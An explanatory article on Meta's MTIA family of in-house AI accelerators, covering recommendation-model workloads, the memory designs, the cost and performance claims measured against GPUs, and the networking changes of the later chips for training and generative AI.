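# MTIA, Meta's family of in-house AI chips

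## Why does Meta design its own AI chips, and what did the first one do?

The Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA) is a family of chips that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, designs for its own data centres. An accelerator is a chip built to speed up one kind of computation, in this case the arithmetic of neural networks. Training sets a network's parameters from data, and inference uses the trained network to answer requests. Despite the family's name, the first MTIA chip did only inference. Meta designed it for recommendation models, which score posts, videos or ads for a given user.

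Meta has renamed its early chips. Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) uses MTIA 100 for the chip that older documents call MTIA 1 or MTIA v1, and MTIA 200 for MTIA 2i, or v2. The later generations are MTIA 300, 400, 450 and 500.

### One request through a recommendation system

When someone opens Instagram, Meta's software has to pick a few posts and ads out of millions, and it has a fraction of a second to do so. No elaborate model could score everything in that time, so Meta uses a funnel. Coburn, Tang and colleagues, in *Meta’s Second Generation AI Chip*, a 2025 paper by Meta's engineers, describe its stages. A retrieval model makes a very cheap pass over the whole pool and keeps 10,000 to 100,000 candidates. An early-ranking model cuts these to a few hundred. A late-ranking model then scores the survivors with much more care, and the user sees the top of its list. The paper gives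 typical figures for each stage:

| Stage | Candidates | Model size | Arithmetic per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 1 million | 50–100 GB | 1–10 million operations |
| Early ranking | 10,000 | 100–300 GB | 10–100 million operations |
| Late ranking | 100 | 100–300 GB | 200 million–2 billion operations |

From the top row to the bottom, the number of candidates falls ten-thousandfold and the arithmetic spent on each one rises two-hundredfold.

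At each stage, the model takes two kinds of input. Quantities, such as a person's age, go through a small neural network. Categories, such as post IDs, cannot be used directly in arithmetic, so the model looks up each ID in an embedding table, a large table with a list of numbers for every item, and adds up the rows it finds. A final network combines the two results into a score.

Embedding tables account for about 90% of the size of these models, yet any one request touches only a few rows. The Facebook paper *RecNMP Accelerating Personalized Recommendation with Near Memory Processing* explains that the next row is hard to predict, so the usual methods of loading data in advance fail, and that the tables are far too big for on-chip memory. Each fetched row needs hardly any arithmetic, so lookups mostly use the memory system and leave the arithmetic units idle.

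Language models do far more arithmetic per parameter than most recommendation models. *First-Generation Inference Accelerator Deployment at Facebook* (Anderson, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lists figures for both kinds. The language model, XLM-R, had 558 million parameters and needed 20 billion operations to process a sentence of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). The larger recommendation model had over 100 billion parameters, roughly 180 times as many, but was listed at 0.1 billion operations, one two-hundredth as many. The gap has narrowed since, because Meta now also runs recommendation models that borrow the Transformer design of language models. Coburn and colleagues put one of these, HSTU, at 80 billion operations per request.

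The ranking also has to meet a deadline, which Anderson and colleagues give as 100 milliseconds for a batch of 150 to 180 items. Because of such limits, *The Architectural Implications of Facebook’s DNN-based Personalized Recommendation* (2019), a study of inference on Facebook's Intel servers, argues for judging a machine by how many items it can rank within the time limit rather than by its speed on a single item. The limit also affects the choice of chip. Most accelerators work best on big batches, because they can reuse each parameter many times after loading it from memory, but bigger batches take longer to process.

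### The terms of the trade

Chip makers advertise peak arithmetic speed in FLOPS, floating-point operations per second, or in TOPS, trillions of operations per second, when the numbers are 8-bit integers (INT8). Real programs run well below these peaks, usually because the arithmetic units are waiting for data, so performance depends heavily on memory. SRAM is on the chip itself and is very fast, but a chip has room for only tens or hundreds of megabytes of it. LPDDR, the kind of memory found in laptops, sits beside the chip. It is cheap and holds a lot, but it is much slower. HBM consists of memory dies stacked inside the chip's package, which makes it fast but expensive.

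Total cost of ownership (TCO) is the cost of buying hardware and running it over its life, including electricity. Engineers at Meta compare chips by performance per unit of TCO (Perf/TCO) or, more crudely, by performance per watt.

### Meta's reasons

Coburn and colleagues write that Meta designs its own chips to lower its total cost of ownership (TCO) and to reduce the risk from unpredictable supplies of GPUs. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the general-purpose accelerators that Nvidia and AMD sell, and Meta has continued to buy them alongside its own chips.

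The cost argument seems to have come first. When Meta unveiled MTIA in May 2023, Joel Coburn, a Meta software engineer, said that GPUs were hard and expensive to deploy for this work because "their efficiency is low for real models" (China Daily, 2023). The concern about supply appears a year later, in slides by Maddury and Kansal (2024), who listed capacity constraints caused by demand for generative AI among the problems with GPUs. MTIA 100 already existed when ChatGPT set off that demand in November 2022, which would explain why the supply argument came later.

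The Next Platform, a trade publication, thought it plausible in its report on the launch that Meta could save money by designing its own chips. Meta controls all of its software and rents no computers to outsiders, so its chip has to run only Meta's own models. A reader commented that a chip vendor spreads its development costs over thousands of customers, while Meta's chip has only one. Both points are fair. The savings on each chip will cover the cost of the design work only if Meta installs a great many of them.

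### Before MTIA: CPUs and bought-in cards

For years Meta ran most of its inference on CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers, but demand outgrew them. Anderson and colleagues report that the number of servers doing inference rose five- to sevenfold in about two years, and that newer models were becoming too complex for CPUs to run fast enough.

Facebook, as Meta was then called, turned to small accelerator cards from an outside vendor. Each drew about 13 watts, carried 16 GB of LPDDR memory and peaked at 30 to 45 TOPS. Since a large recommendation model did not fit on one card, engineers attached six to each host CPU and divided the embedding tables among them. For every request, each card looked up the rows it held and passed the results to the others through a switch. The cards then split the remaining arithmetic by candidate while also doing the lookups for the next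 request. About a third of the cores did lookups, a ratio the engineers found by trying the possible splits by hand. This setup let Facebook serve a recommendation model with five times the arithmetic and twice the parameters of the ones it was then using.

The cards were very probably Intel's NNP-I. *Meta Custom Silicon* (Patel and Wong, 2023) reports that Meta used the NNP-I heavily for a time before moving to GPUs. Coburn gave the same account at the MTIA launch, saying that the models soon outgrew the cards and that Meta switched to GPUs for their greater computing power. Meta had started designing MTIA 100 in 2020, while it was still working with the purchased cards.

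### MTIA 100

Meta's *MTIA v1* (2023) gives the chip's main specifications. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made it on a 7-nanometre process, which was no longer TSMC's most advanced, and it ran at a modest 800 MHz. It had 64 identical compute blocks, called processing elements (PEs), in an 8×8 grid. Each PE combined two small processor cores with fixed circuits for jobs such as matrix multiplication. The chip's peak speed was 102.4 TOPS at INT8, or 51.2 TFLOPS (trillion FLOPS) with 16-bit floating-point numbers (FP16). Meta at first gave 25 watts as the design limit, but Coburn and colleagues later listed 25 watts as the typical power and 35 watts as the limit.

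Meta designed MTIA 100's memory around recommendation models. The chip had no HBM. It had 128 MB of SRAM, which delivered 800 GB per second, and 32 to 64 GB of LPDDR, which delivered 176 GB per second. To stay busy at its peak FP16 speed, the chip would have to perform about 290 operations on every byte it fetched from LPDDR, but only 64 on every byte from SRAM. The neural-network layers of the recommendation models in Anderson and colleagues' paper required 80 to 90 operations per byte. This comparison is rough, since the count changes with the number format and the batch size, but it suggests why the design made sense. The huge embedding tables could sit in cheap LPDDR, while the network layers' parameters, some tens of megabytes, could stay in SRAM, where the chip could read them fast enough.

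Each server held twelve of these chips, with switches that let them exchange data without involving the host CPU. The Next Platform calculated that such a server, at 780 watts, offered 1.58 TOPS per watt, almost the same as the 1.57 of Nvidia's DGX H100, a much larger machine with eight newer GPUs. MTIA 100 therefore had no real efficiency advantage in peak arithmetic, so the argument for using it depended on how it performed on actual models.

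Meta tested that with five of its recommendation models, from simple to complex, measuring the arithmetic that MTIA 100, the NNP-I and an unnamed GPU delivered per watt. It reported that MTIA 100 was more efficient than both other chips on the two simple models and the two of medium complexity. On the second medium model, MTIA 100 delivered 0.063 TFLOPS per watt, about 20% more than the GPU's 0.052, and the NNP-I delivered 0.040. On the complex model, MTIA 100 delivered 0.061 and the NNP-I 0.012, but the GPU delivered 0.129, more than twice as much as Meta's chip.

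MTIA 100's figure hardly changed between those two models, while the GPU's improved. Meta's explanation was that its chip handled the small matrices and small batches of simple models well, but the GPU's software was much better tuned than its own for the large matrices of complex models. Meta expected its software to catch up, and had some reason to. Roman Levenstein, an engineering director at Meta, said at the launch that MTIA 100 reached up to twice the GPU's performance per watt on fully connected layers, the matrix multiplications that take up most of the running time.

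Meta made all of these measurements itself, and they cover only power, which is one part of TCO. The results also depend on which GPU Meta used for comparison. After asking around, Patel and Wong concluded that it was probably from Nvidia's older Ampere generation. They thought this was fair enough for a chip from 2021, but said MTIA 100 would lose to Nvidia's newer GPUs on most workloads.

MTIA 100's peak at FP16 was about 2 TFLOPS per watt for the chip alone, or 0.8 counting the whole server's power, so the 0.063 it delivered on that medium model was roughly 3% to 8% of its peak. Coburn had complained that GPUs have low efficiency on real models, and the same was true of Meta's chip.

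### A rollout that did not happen

In *Meta AI Chip Targeted Recommenders*, an analysis for the research firm TechInsights, Joshi called MTIA 100 mediocre based on Meta's own data. He wrote that Meta had planned a full-scale rollout for 2022 but then decided against using the chip widely.

An April 2023 Reuters report, which Cyprus Mail ran as *Inside Meta's scramble to catch up on AI* (2023), agrees. Two people familiar with the matter said Meta had begun using an in-house inference chip alongside its CPUs, but by 2021 this combination was slower and less efficient than a system built around GPUs, which could also run a wider range of models. One source said executives cancelled a large rollout planned for 2022 and ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs instead. Meta declined to comment on the chip's performance or on whether it had abandoned the chip.

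The cancellation itself is thinly sourced, and Joshi may have relied on the same story. The timing is also a little tight. Patel and Wong dated the chip in Meta's launch video to late August 2021 from its markings, which left Meta only a few months to find it disappointing by the end of that year. But nothing Meta has published since contradicts the main point. A second Reuters story, FBC News' *Meta announces AI training and inference chip project* (2023), noted that Meta's launch posts presented the chip as a learning opportunity, and Coburn and colleagues later called it "experimental".

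Meta probably changed its plan because its recommendation models became more complex. It had designed MTIA 100 in 2020 around models that needed little arithmetic, and the GPU did better on complex ones. Meta kept mostly software and experience from the project. Patel and Wong describe the chip as a way to develop the compilers that let models written in PyTorch, the programming framework Meta's engineers use, run on Meta's own hardware. The lessons Meta described were mainly about moving data. It reported that communication took up a significant part of the running time, and that for several hardware generations memory and the links between chips had gained speed much more slowly than arithmetic had.

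## How does the second-generation chip work, and is it cheaper than a GPU?

Meta's second chip, MTIA 200, keeps the layout of MTIA 100, with an 8×8 grid of processing elements (PEs), shared SRAM around the grid and LPDDR memory beside the chip. Its peak speed is about 3.5 times that of MTIA 100. TSMC makes it on a 5-nanometre process, so Meta could fit twice as many logic gates on a die only 13% larger. It runs at 1.35 GHz instead of 800 MHz. Coburn et al. (2025), the main source on the chip, put its power limit at 85 watts and its typical power at 65 watts. Meta (2024) gave 90 watts when it announced the chip.

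On four models that Meta tested, MTIA 200 was three times as fast as MTIA 100. XPU.pub's *Meta MTIA Metes Out Recommendations* pointed out that power had risen 3.6-fold, from the 25 watts Meta first gave as MTIA 100's limit to 90 watts. Meta later listed MTIA 100 at 35 watts, which would make the rise about 2.6-fold and the new chip somewhat more efficient.

### Inside a processing element

Each network layer of a recommendation model multiplies its inputs by a large grid of weights, which are the parameters it learned in training. MTIA 200 splits such a matrix multiplication into blocks and spreads them over its 64 PEs. Within one PE, the work goes like this:

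1. One of two small processor cores, which use the open RISC-V instruction set, runs the program. It does none of the multiplying. It issues commands to a command processor, a circuit that holds each command until its data is ready.
2. A unit for moving data, the fabric interface, copies blocks of inputs and weights into the PE's own 384 KB of local memory.
3. The dot product engine loads one block and keeps it, then streams the other block past it, multiplying and adding as it goes.
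4. The reduction engine adds up the partial results. If several PEs share one multiplication, it passes its sums on to the next PE.
5. The SIMD engine, which applies one operation to many numbers at once, performs the layer's final step, such as a non-linear function. The fabric interface then copies the result out.

These steps overlap, so the fabric interface can fetch the next block while the dot product engine works on the current one. According to *Triton for MTIA* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the hardware keeps the steps in order using circular buffers in local memory. Each buffer has one pointer marking how far data has been written and another marking how far it has been read. If an engine tries to read past the write pointer, the hardware blocks it until the data arrives. The RISC-V cores can therefore queue many commands without checking on each one.

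A dot product engine peaks at 2.76 TFLOPS with 16-bit numbers. At 1.35 GHz, that is about 1,024 multiplications and as many additions in every clock cycle. The chip's 64 PEs together peak at 177 TFLOPS. Coburn and colleagues reached more than 92% of this peak when multiplying matrices about 2,000 numbers wide. Their first programs did worse because the cores could not issue simple commands fast enough to keep the engines busy, so the engineers switched to commands that each do more work.

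A GPU, by contrast, runs thousands of threads, each handling its own data, and when one group of threads is waiting for memory the hardware switches to another. It also manages much of its fast memory automatically. On MTIA 200, software has to manage all of this, which makes the chip harder to program. Zhu and colleagues tried to make this easier with a compiler for Triton, a language commonly used to write GPU kernels (small programs for single operations). Of 16 GPU kernels they moved to MTIA 200, 11 ran directly and fast enough to use. Matrix multiplications written in Triton reached over 80% of the hardware's limit, about as good as expert-written C++. Meta now uses Triton kernels in about 60 types of production model on the chip.

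Gaps in MTIA's software can take weeks to fill and can slow down requests. *KernelEvolve* (2025) estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimise a kernel for each new platform, and describes a system of AI agents built to do it in hours. If the chip lacks a kernel for one step in preparing a model's inputs, Meta may have to run that preparation on separate CPU servers. For one production model on MTIA, doing so raised the latency of the slowest 1% of requests to 97 milliseconds, from 61 when clients prepared the data themselves, which is close to the 100-millisecond budget for serving ads.

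### A large SRAM and no HBM

MTIA 200 has 256 MB of shared SRAM, which delivers 2.7 TB per second. Its off-chip memory is 64 to 128 GB of LPDDR, which delivers 204.8 GB per second, about a thirteenth as much. Meta left out HBM to save money and power.

SRAM bandwidth more than tripled from MTIA 100 to MTIA 200, but LPDDR bandwidth rose by only 16%. (Coburn and colleagues write that LPDDR bandwidth rose about 1.4-fold, which does not match their own table.) To run at its peak FP16 speed, MTIA 200 would have to perform about 860 operations on every byte it fetched from LPDDR, compared with about 290 for MTIA 100. It still needs only about 65 operations per byte fetched from SRAM. So the new chip depends even more than the old one on having its data in SRAM.

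Software divides the chip's SRAM, in pieces of 32 MB, between scratch memory that the program controls and a cache that the hardware manages. The scratch memory holds the activations, the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer, because evicting them would mean first writing them to slow LPDDR memory. The cache holds the weights, which do not change while the model runs, so the hardware can discard them and fetch them again later.

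With this arrangement, Coburn and colleagues found over 95% of the data for the dense layers (the matrix multiplications) in SRAM, along with 40–60% of the embedding lookups. SRAM is thirteen times as fast as LPDDR, so LPDDR doesn't slow the chip if it supplies no more than about one byte in thirteen. At a 95% hit rate it supplies one in twenty, so the dense layers can run at close to SRAM speed. Finding half of the lookups in SRAM roughly doubles their speed compared with using LPDDR alone, though they still can't get close to SRAM speed. The engineers were surprised to find so many there, given how irregular the lookups are, but presumably some posts and ads recur often.

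The batch size also has to be chosen so that the activations fit in the SRAM, because a bigger batch produces more of them and performance drops sharply if they overflow.

Memory bandwidth limits the chip's speed on some large layers. Coburn and colleagues describe one with 109 MB of weights, run at a batch size of 512. Reading those weights from LPDDR takes at least 0.53 milliseconds, while the arithmetic would take 0.32 milliseconds at peak speed, so faster arithmetic units would not help. The engineers cut latency by 45% by fetching weights in advance and broadcasting them to several PEs at once. This used over 95% of LPDDR's bandwidth, leaving almost no room for further gains.

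Coburn and colleagues contradict themselves about how complex a model the chip can run. In one passage they call 2 billion operations per candidate unattainable because LPDDR would limit the chip. In another they write that it should handle at least 2 billion, and that it already runs HSTU-based ranking models that need over 10 billion efficiently in small batches. The most complex of the nine production models whose results they report needs 1 billion. The chip has enough raw computing power for 2 billion, since at peak speed it could score about 88,000 such candidates a second. Both passages are probably right about some models, because models with the same number of operations can need to fit different amounts of data in SRAM.

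### Why language models run too slowly

The problem is much clearer for language models. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read all the weights for each token. Llama2-7B has 7 billion weights, which take up 14 GB at two bytes each. Reading them at 204.8 GB per second takes about 68 milliseconds, longer than the 60 milliseconds Meta allows per token. The SRAM helps little because it can hold less than 2% of the weights.

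Coburn and colleagues tested Llama2-7B on MTIA 200, and it missed the limit, as expected from this calculation. It met the other target of producing the first token within 600 milliseconds. Before producing that token, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens together, so it can use each weight many times after reading it. The slightly larger Llama3 8B also missed the limit and met the first-token target.

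Storing the weights as 8-bit numbers would, in principle, halve the reading time to 34 milliseconds. Serving several users at once would spread the reading over more tokens, but each user would wait just as long. Meta could also split a model over several chips, but the chips in a server communicate over PCIe, the ordinary connection for expansion cards. Coburn and colleagues list the lack of a fast network between chips among the reasons MTIA 200 is unsuitable for the 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama. They designed the chip for recommendation models, before ChatGPT was released.

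### What Meta reports about cost

Meta packs 24 MTIA 200 chips into a server, two to a card, with two CPUs. It uses the same basic server design for its GPUs, and Coburn and colleagues report that 24 of their chips perform about as well as eight GPUs. Their main claim is that, for the models Meta has launched on MTIA 200, the chip lowers TCO by 44% on average compared with GPUs. Doing the same work for 56% of the cost means doing 1.79 times as much work per dollar. They also give results for nine production models, five of low complexity (LC) and four of high complexity (HC), with the GPU's performance set to 1:

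| Model | Million operations per candidate | Perf/TCO | Perf/Watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC1 | 15 | 2.02 | 1.21 |
| LC2 | 50 | 1.52 | 0.91 |
| LC3 | 57 | 1.53 | 0.90 |
| LC4 | 91 | 1.68 | 1.01 |
| LC5 | 105 | 2.10 | 1.20 |
| HC1 | 480 | 1.80 | 1.06 |
| HC2 | 600 | 1.33 | 0.80 |
| HC3 | 940 | 1.70 | 1.02 |
| HC4 | 1,000 | 1.38 | 0.83 |

MTIA 200 delivers more performance per dollar of total cost of ownership (Perf/TCO) than the GPU on all nine models. Its performance per watt (Perf/Watt) is about the same, averaging 0.99 times the GPU's, with four models below the GPU. Dividing each model's Perf/TCO ratio by its Perf/Watt ratio gives a value between 1.66 and 1.75, so for every model, each watt's worth of MTIA hardware costs Meta roughly 40% less to own than the GPU equivalent.

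That makes sense if most of the TCO is the purchase price. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), a Meta paper on training recommendation models with AMD's GPUs, describes power as a small share of TCO. Meta favoured AMD's MI350X there because it cost less to own than Nvidia's B200, although the B200 did more work per watt. If the purchase price does make up most of the TCO, MTIA's advantage would shrink if Meta could get cheaper GPUs.

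The cost of making MTIA 200 is not public. The Next Platform's *With MTIA v2 Chip, Meta Can Do AI Inference, But Not Training* guessed $2,000 to $3,000 per card, against at least $30,000 for Nvidia's H100. Twelve cards would then cost $24,000 to $36,000, and eight H100s at least $240,000. A gap that wide is hard to reconcile with a saving of only 44%. Either the guess is too low, Meta's baseline was a much cheaper GPU, or its TCO includes large costs other than the accelerators.

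Coburn and colleagues do not name the GPU. XPU.pub's *Meta Bares MTIA Roadmap, Accelerates NPU Development* (2026) reports that Meta compared the chip with Nvidia GPUs but does not give a model either. By The Next Platform's figures for 8-bit arithmetic, eight H100s have nearly twice the peak speed of 24 MTIA 200 chips, so matching them would be impressive. Matching eight of Nvidia's L40S GPUs would be unremarkable, because XPU.pub credits each L40S with twice the matrix arithmetic speed of an MTIA 200, which gives eight of them only two-thirds of the MTIA server's peak. ServeTheHome's *Meta AI Acceleration in the Next-Gen Meta MTIA for Recommendation Inference* (2024) commented that an earlier set of results, which Meta showed at the Hot Chips conference, was also hard to judge without knowing the baseline.

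It is also unclear how Meta calculated the average saving of 44%. A simple mean of the nine Perf/TCO figures is 1.67, which corresponds to a saving of 40%. Meta may have given more weight to the models it runs most, or included other models. The average covers only models that Meta chose to move to MTIA 200, and Meta leaves unsuitable ones on GPUs, so the same saving should not be expected on everything it runs.

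One of Meta's five most important recommendation models, which brings in a significant share of its ad revenue, started out on MTIA 200 with half the GPU's Perf/TCO. After eight months of tuning, it reached 180% of the GPU's. (The model seems to be HC3, which is listed at 170% in the table.) Over the same period, Meta's engineers kept improving the model, and its arithmetic grew from 140 million to 940 million operations per candidate.

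Much of the gain came from combining operations, so that data stayed close to the arithmetic units. Meta also improved scheduling. The model's embedding tables were too big for one chip, so Meta spread them over two, and each request needed several lookup jobs before the final network could run. Sometimes a chip started the lookups for the next request before finishing the current one. The engineers merged the lookup jobs into half as many, and the latency of the slowest 1% of requests fell from 99 to 86 milliseconds. The limit was 100, so the chips could take on more traffic.

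Meta's engineers also adapted the model to the chip. One proposed change would have tripled the embedding data entering the final network, but it cut throughput on MTIA 200 by 90% because the activations no longer fit in SRAM. The engineers rejected it and instead added two small layers, which improved the model's predictions about as much. This complicates the comparison with GPUs, since a GPU with HBM might have run the rejected version without such a large slowdown.

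*Next Gen MTIA* (Maddury, Kansal and Wu, 2024) reported that four to six months of tuning more than doubled the performance of other complex models. Coburn and colleagues write that they spent more time on HC1 than on HC2 and HC4 because it earns more, and HC1 does score better. Meta had originally optimised its existing models for GPUs, so the chip was not being compared with an untuned GPU baseline.

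The best evidence for MTIA 200 comes from live traffic. Meta ran the same models on MTIA 200 and GPUs in the same data-centre regions, split users between them, and compared everything from prediction accuracy to ad revenue. Coburn and colleagues report that MTIA 200 met its latency targets with comparable model quality, and that its Perf/TCO and Perf/Watt were 5% to 90% better in production than in offline tests with recorded traffic. They attribute this partly to the chip's small size, which lets Meta match the spare capacity it keeps for busy hours more closely to each model's needs and leave less hardware idle.

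### Running it in production

The chip's cheap LPDDR memory has no built-in error correction, and when designing the chip Meta did not know how often errors would occur. Of the first 1,700 servers it checked, 24% had memory errors, usually on a single card. With twelve cards per server, that is about one card in fifty. Engineers deliberately injected errors and found that a single flipped bit in an embedding index or a weight could ruin the output. They considered protecting only the most sensitive data, or leaving errors uncorrected, but the teams responsible for the apps expected more false rankings than they could investigate. So Meta turned on error correction in the chip's memory controller, which reduces throughput by 10–15%. The results above already include that loss.

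Meta recovered some speed by raising the clock. It had designed MTIA 200 to run at 1.1 GHz, which would have given the chip a peak of about 144 TFLOPS. Engineers then ran ten tests on each of about 3,000 chips at 1.1, 1.25 and 1.35 GHz and found almost no more failures at 1.35 GHz than at the lower speeds. The 23% faster clock raised throughput by 5–20%, depending on the model.

After six months in production, Meta cut the power budget for each rack by nearly 40% because the chips used less power than expected. Meta had based its first estimates on models not yet optimised for the chip. To set the new budget, engineers measured a server's power use with all 24 chips under heavy traffic from the two most demanding models, which hardly ever happens in practice. They also measured busy production servers, and used the higher of the two figures.

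The worst fault that Coburn and colleagues describe was a deadlock. In stress tests in 2024, about 1% of servers lost contact with an MTIA chip, and about 0.1% of production servers running certain models had a similar problem under heavy load. The chip's control core, which coordinates the PEs, was trying to read from the host's memory. PCIe's rules required the reply to wait for earlier transfers to finish, but those transfers were stuck in the on-chip network, which was waiting for the control core, which was waiting for the reply. Meta fixed this with a firmware update that moved the data into the chip's own SRAM, so the core no longer had to read it from the host. Owning the chip made such fixes much easier. Meta released 23 firmware updates for MTIA 200 that year, compared with one or two a year for its GPUs.

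Two features meant to speed up the chip have seen little use. The dot product engine can double its speed by skipping zeros if two of every four weights are zero, but forcing that many weights to zero made many of Meta's models less accurate. The chip can also convert numbers to INT8 as it runs, and Maddury and colleagues reported over 99.95% accuracy for this in 2024. INT8 doubles the speed of the dot product engine, but the conversion takes time, which reduces the gain to about 1.6-fold on large multiplications. The gain over a whole model is often only a few percent, so Meta still runs most of its recommendation models in FP16. The chip's highest advertised speed, 708 TOPS, requires both features at once and is four times the 177 TFLOPS available to those models.

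## How were the later chips changed for training and generative AI?

MTIA 100 and MTIA 200 only run models that are already trained. Meta designed their successor, MTIA 300, to train recommendation models, which depends more on how fast the chips can exchange data than on how fast they do arithmetic. Much of MTIA 300's networking also suits generative AI, which became the main focus of MTIA 400, 450 and 500.

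### Why training strains the network

Recommendation models are hard to train partly because of their embedding tables, which can hold over 99% of a model's parameters (Krishnamurthy and Bland, *MTIA 300*, 2026). One model that Meta trains has 150 billion parameters, which take up 300 GB at two bytes each. An MTIA 300 has only 216 GB of memory, and training also needs room for intermediate results. Meta therefore splits the tables across many accelerators, but the model's neural network is small enough for each accelerator to hold a full copy.

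Each accelerator trains on its own share of the examples. Most of the embedding rows it needs are on other accelerators, so the accelerators exchange rows in an operation called AllToAll. Each accelerator then computes its gradients, which indicate how its copy of the network should change. AllReduce adds up the gradients from all the accelerators and sends every accelerator the total, so the copies stay identical. The training software also uses AllGather, which gives every accelerator the pieces stored on the others.

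Engineers call these operations collectives. *HCCL* (Bland, Antunes and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the software that runs them on MTIA 300, examines two real training jobs, one on 40 accelerators and the other on 256. The messages were mostly medium-sized and large, and AllToAll took the most time.

NCCL, the usual library for collectives on Nvidia's GPUs, runs them on the same processors that do the training arithmetic. It uses only a few of those processors, but they are unavailable for training arithmetic until the collective finishes.

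### One AllReduce on MTIA 300

MTIA 300 consists of several chiplets, small dies that share one package. A compute chiplet holds a 12×6 grid of processing elements (PEs), and two network chiplets hold six network interfaces each. The memory is HBM, which Meta left out of its first two chips.

A common way to perform an AllReduce is to arrange the accelerators in a ring. Suppose there are four, and each divides its list of gradients into quarters. The first accelerator sends one quarter to its neighbour, which adds its own values for that quarter and sends the sum onward. The other quarters travel round the ring at the same time, from different starting points. After three steps, each accelerator holds the complete sum for one quarter, and after three more, every accelerator has all four sums. With *n* accelerators, each one sends 2(*n* − 1)/*n* times the size of its list, which is 1.5 times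 with four accelerators and always less than twice.

Before an AllReduce begins on MTIA 300, HCCL, Meta's library for collectives, runs on the host CPU and compiles the whole operation into lists of instructions, such as sending a block of data, waiting for one, or adding two together. Each list records which instructions must finish before others can start. HCCL copies the lists into the chip's memory, and the exchange then runs without the CPU.

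When the program reaches the AllReduce, a control core on the chip sends the lists to the message engines. The chip has 16 of these engines, separate from the PEs, and each contains a small RISC-V core that works through its list. One engine's core cannot keep all the network interfaces busy, so HCCL can divide the data among several rings and assign the rings to different engines.

To send a block, a message engine writes the instruction directly into a network interface's memory. Normally the interface receives only a signal and then has to fetch the instruction, so skipping the fetch saves about 800 nanoseconds. The interface reads the block from HBM and sends it to the next accelerator. There, a near-memory unit, a simple circuit for copying and adding, adds the block to the local values. Together these units can process 2.8 TB per second, more than twice what the network can deliver,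 so the additions don't slow the transfers.

Each of the twelve network interfaces carries 800 gigabits (100 GB) per second, for a total of 1.2 TB per second. Bland and colleagues describe an initial set-up that uses only ten. Eight connect the 16 accelerators in a rack into a scale-up domain, a group whose links are fast enough for the accelerators to work closely on one model. Two connect to other racks, and Meta keeps the last two in reserve.

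### What Meta measured

To test whether the message engines leave the PEs free, Bland and colleagues ran a large matrix multiplication on 16 accelerators while 100 collectives ran one after another in the background. The multiplication slowed by about 0.5%, probably because the network interfaces were also reading from HBM. Krishnamurthy and Bland say GPUs, by contrast, can slow down by over 20%. They don't name a GPU or describe a test for that figure, so it may be closer to a bad case than to an average.

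Collectives within a rack reached up to 940 GB per second. The initial set-up assigns eight interfaces to traffic inside the rack, and these can carry only 800 GB per second, so the test must have used more than eight. Krishnamurthy and Bland give the limit within a rack as 1 TB per second, which would fit the result.

Each accelerator has only 200 GB per second of bandwidth between racks. In an AllGather on 128 accelerators, HCCL still reached 838 GB per second by sending as little data as possible between racks and then sharing it inside each one. This helps much less with AllToAll, because every accelerator needs different data. AllToAll takes more training time than any other collective, and it also slows down the most on large jobs. With two full racks, half of its traffic has to cross between them, which would limit the total speed to about 400 GB per second.

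For the 150-billion-parameter model, trained on 40 accelerators, Meta reports that communication was 3.9 times faster than on an "equivalent GPU cluster". Meta doesn't name the GPU, but it may be Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. Bland and colleagues cite an earlier comparison with the H100, from Meta's 2026 ISCA conference paper on MTIA 300. In that comparison, MTIA 300 had a clear advantage with 16 or more accelerators or with messages over 16 MB, while the H100 tended to be faster on small messages. Bland and colleagues attribute MTIA 300's advantage to its larger scale-up domain and its 2.2 times higher bandwidth within that domain.

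The 3.9-fold gain applies only to communication time. If communication took up a fraction *f* of the training time on the GPUs and nothing else changed, training as a whole would be 1/(1 − *f* + *f*/3.9) times as fast. The speedup would be about 1.3 times if *f* were 30%, and 1.6 times if it were 50%. It would be smaller if the GPUs already did some of the communication during the arithmetic.

ServeTheHome's *Meta’s MTIA Custom AI Silicon at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a live report on Meta's talk at the Hot Chips conference, gives a broader speedup of over 1.8-fold for the forward and backward passes. In these passes, a model makes its predictions and then computes its gradients. The report doesn't name the model or the GPU used for comparison. It also says that the chip "achieves parity with GPUs at a competitive TCO" (total cost of ownership), but parity is hard to reconcile with a 1.8-fold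 speedup unless the speedup covers only part of the work. Faster communication alone would explain a 1.8-fold gain only if communication had taken up about 60% of the GPUs' time. ServeTheHome mainly credits the chip's memory and cache bandwidth and its specialised circuits, so the 1.8 and 3.9 figures probably measure different things.

### Small messages

Generative AI puts a different load on the network. Many language models now use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. If the experts are on different chips, the chips exchange tokens by AllToAll. During inference these messages are often small, so the delay before each exchange matters more than bandwidth. The amount of data to send also depends on the router's output, which makes it hard to compile the exchange in advance.

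Bland and colleagues worked on this problem with MTIA 300, partly to prepare for later chips. In one method, the PEs write instructions directly to the network interfaces, without waiting for a message engine to schedule them. Collectives within a rack then took less than 6 microseconds. In another, HCCL starts a collective early, and it waits for a signal from the PEs. The message sizes are filled in at the last moment. One such collective was open for 123 microseconds but took only 31 of them to finish once the PEs were ready.

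### MTIA 400: more memory bandwidth and more arithmetic

Language models also need much more from each chip, especially more memory bandwidth than MTIA 200 had. MTIA 400 has eight stacks of HBM that deliver 9.4 TB per second, about 46 times as much as MTIA 200's LPDDR. At that speed, reading the weights of Llama2-7B for each token would take about 1.5 milliseconds instead of 68.

MTIA 400 has two compute chiplets, and Meta says it does 8-bit arithmetic five times as fast as MTIA 300. ServeTheHome describes an 8×6 grid of PEs on the compute chiplet, plus a spare row in case some are defective. Two such grids would have 96 working PEs, only a third more than MTIA 300, so most of the gain must come from faster PEs, each of which has more multiplication circuits.

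The chip can also calculate with 4-bit numbers. Four bits can represent only 16 values, too few to cover the range of numbers in a model, so each block of numbers in the MX4 format shares a factor that scales those values to the block's range. MX8 does the same with 8-bit numbers. MTIA 400 peaks at 12 PFLOPS (12,000 TFLOPS) in MX4, twice its 8-bit speed. Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 8 also halves the data the chip has to read for each token. The drawback is coarser rounding, which can make a model less accurate.

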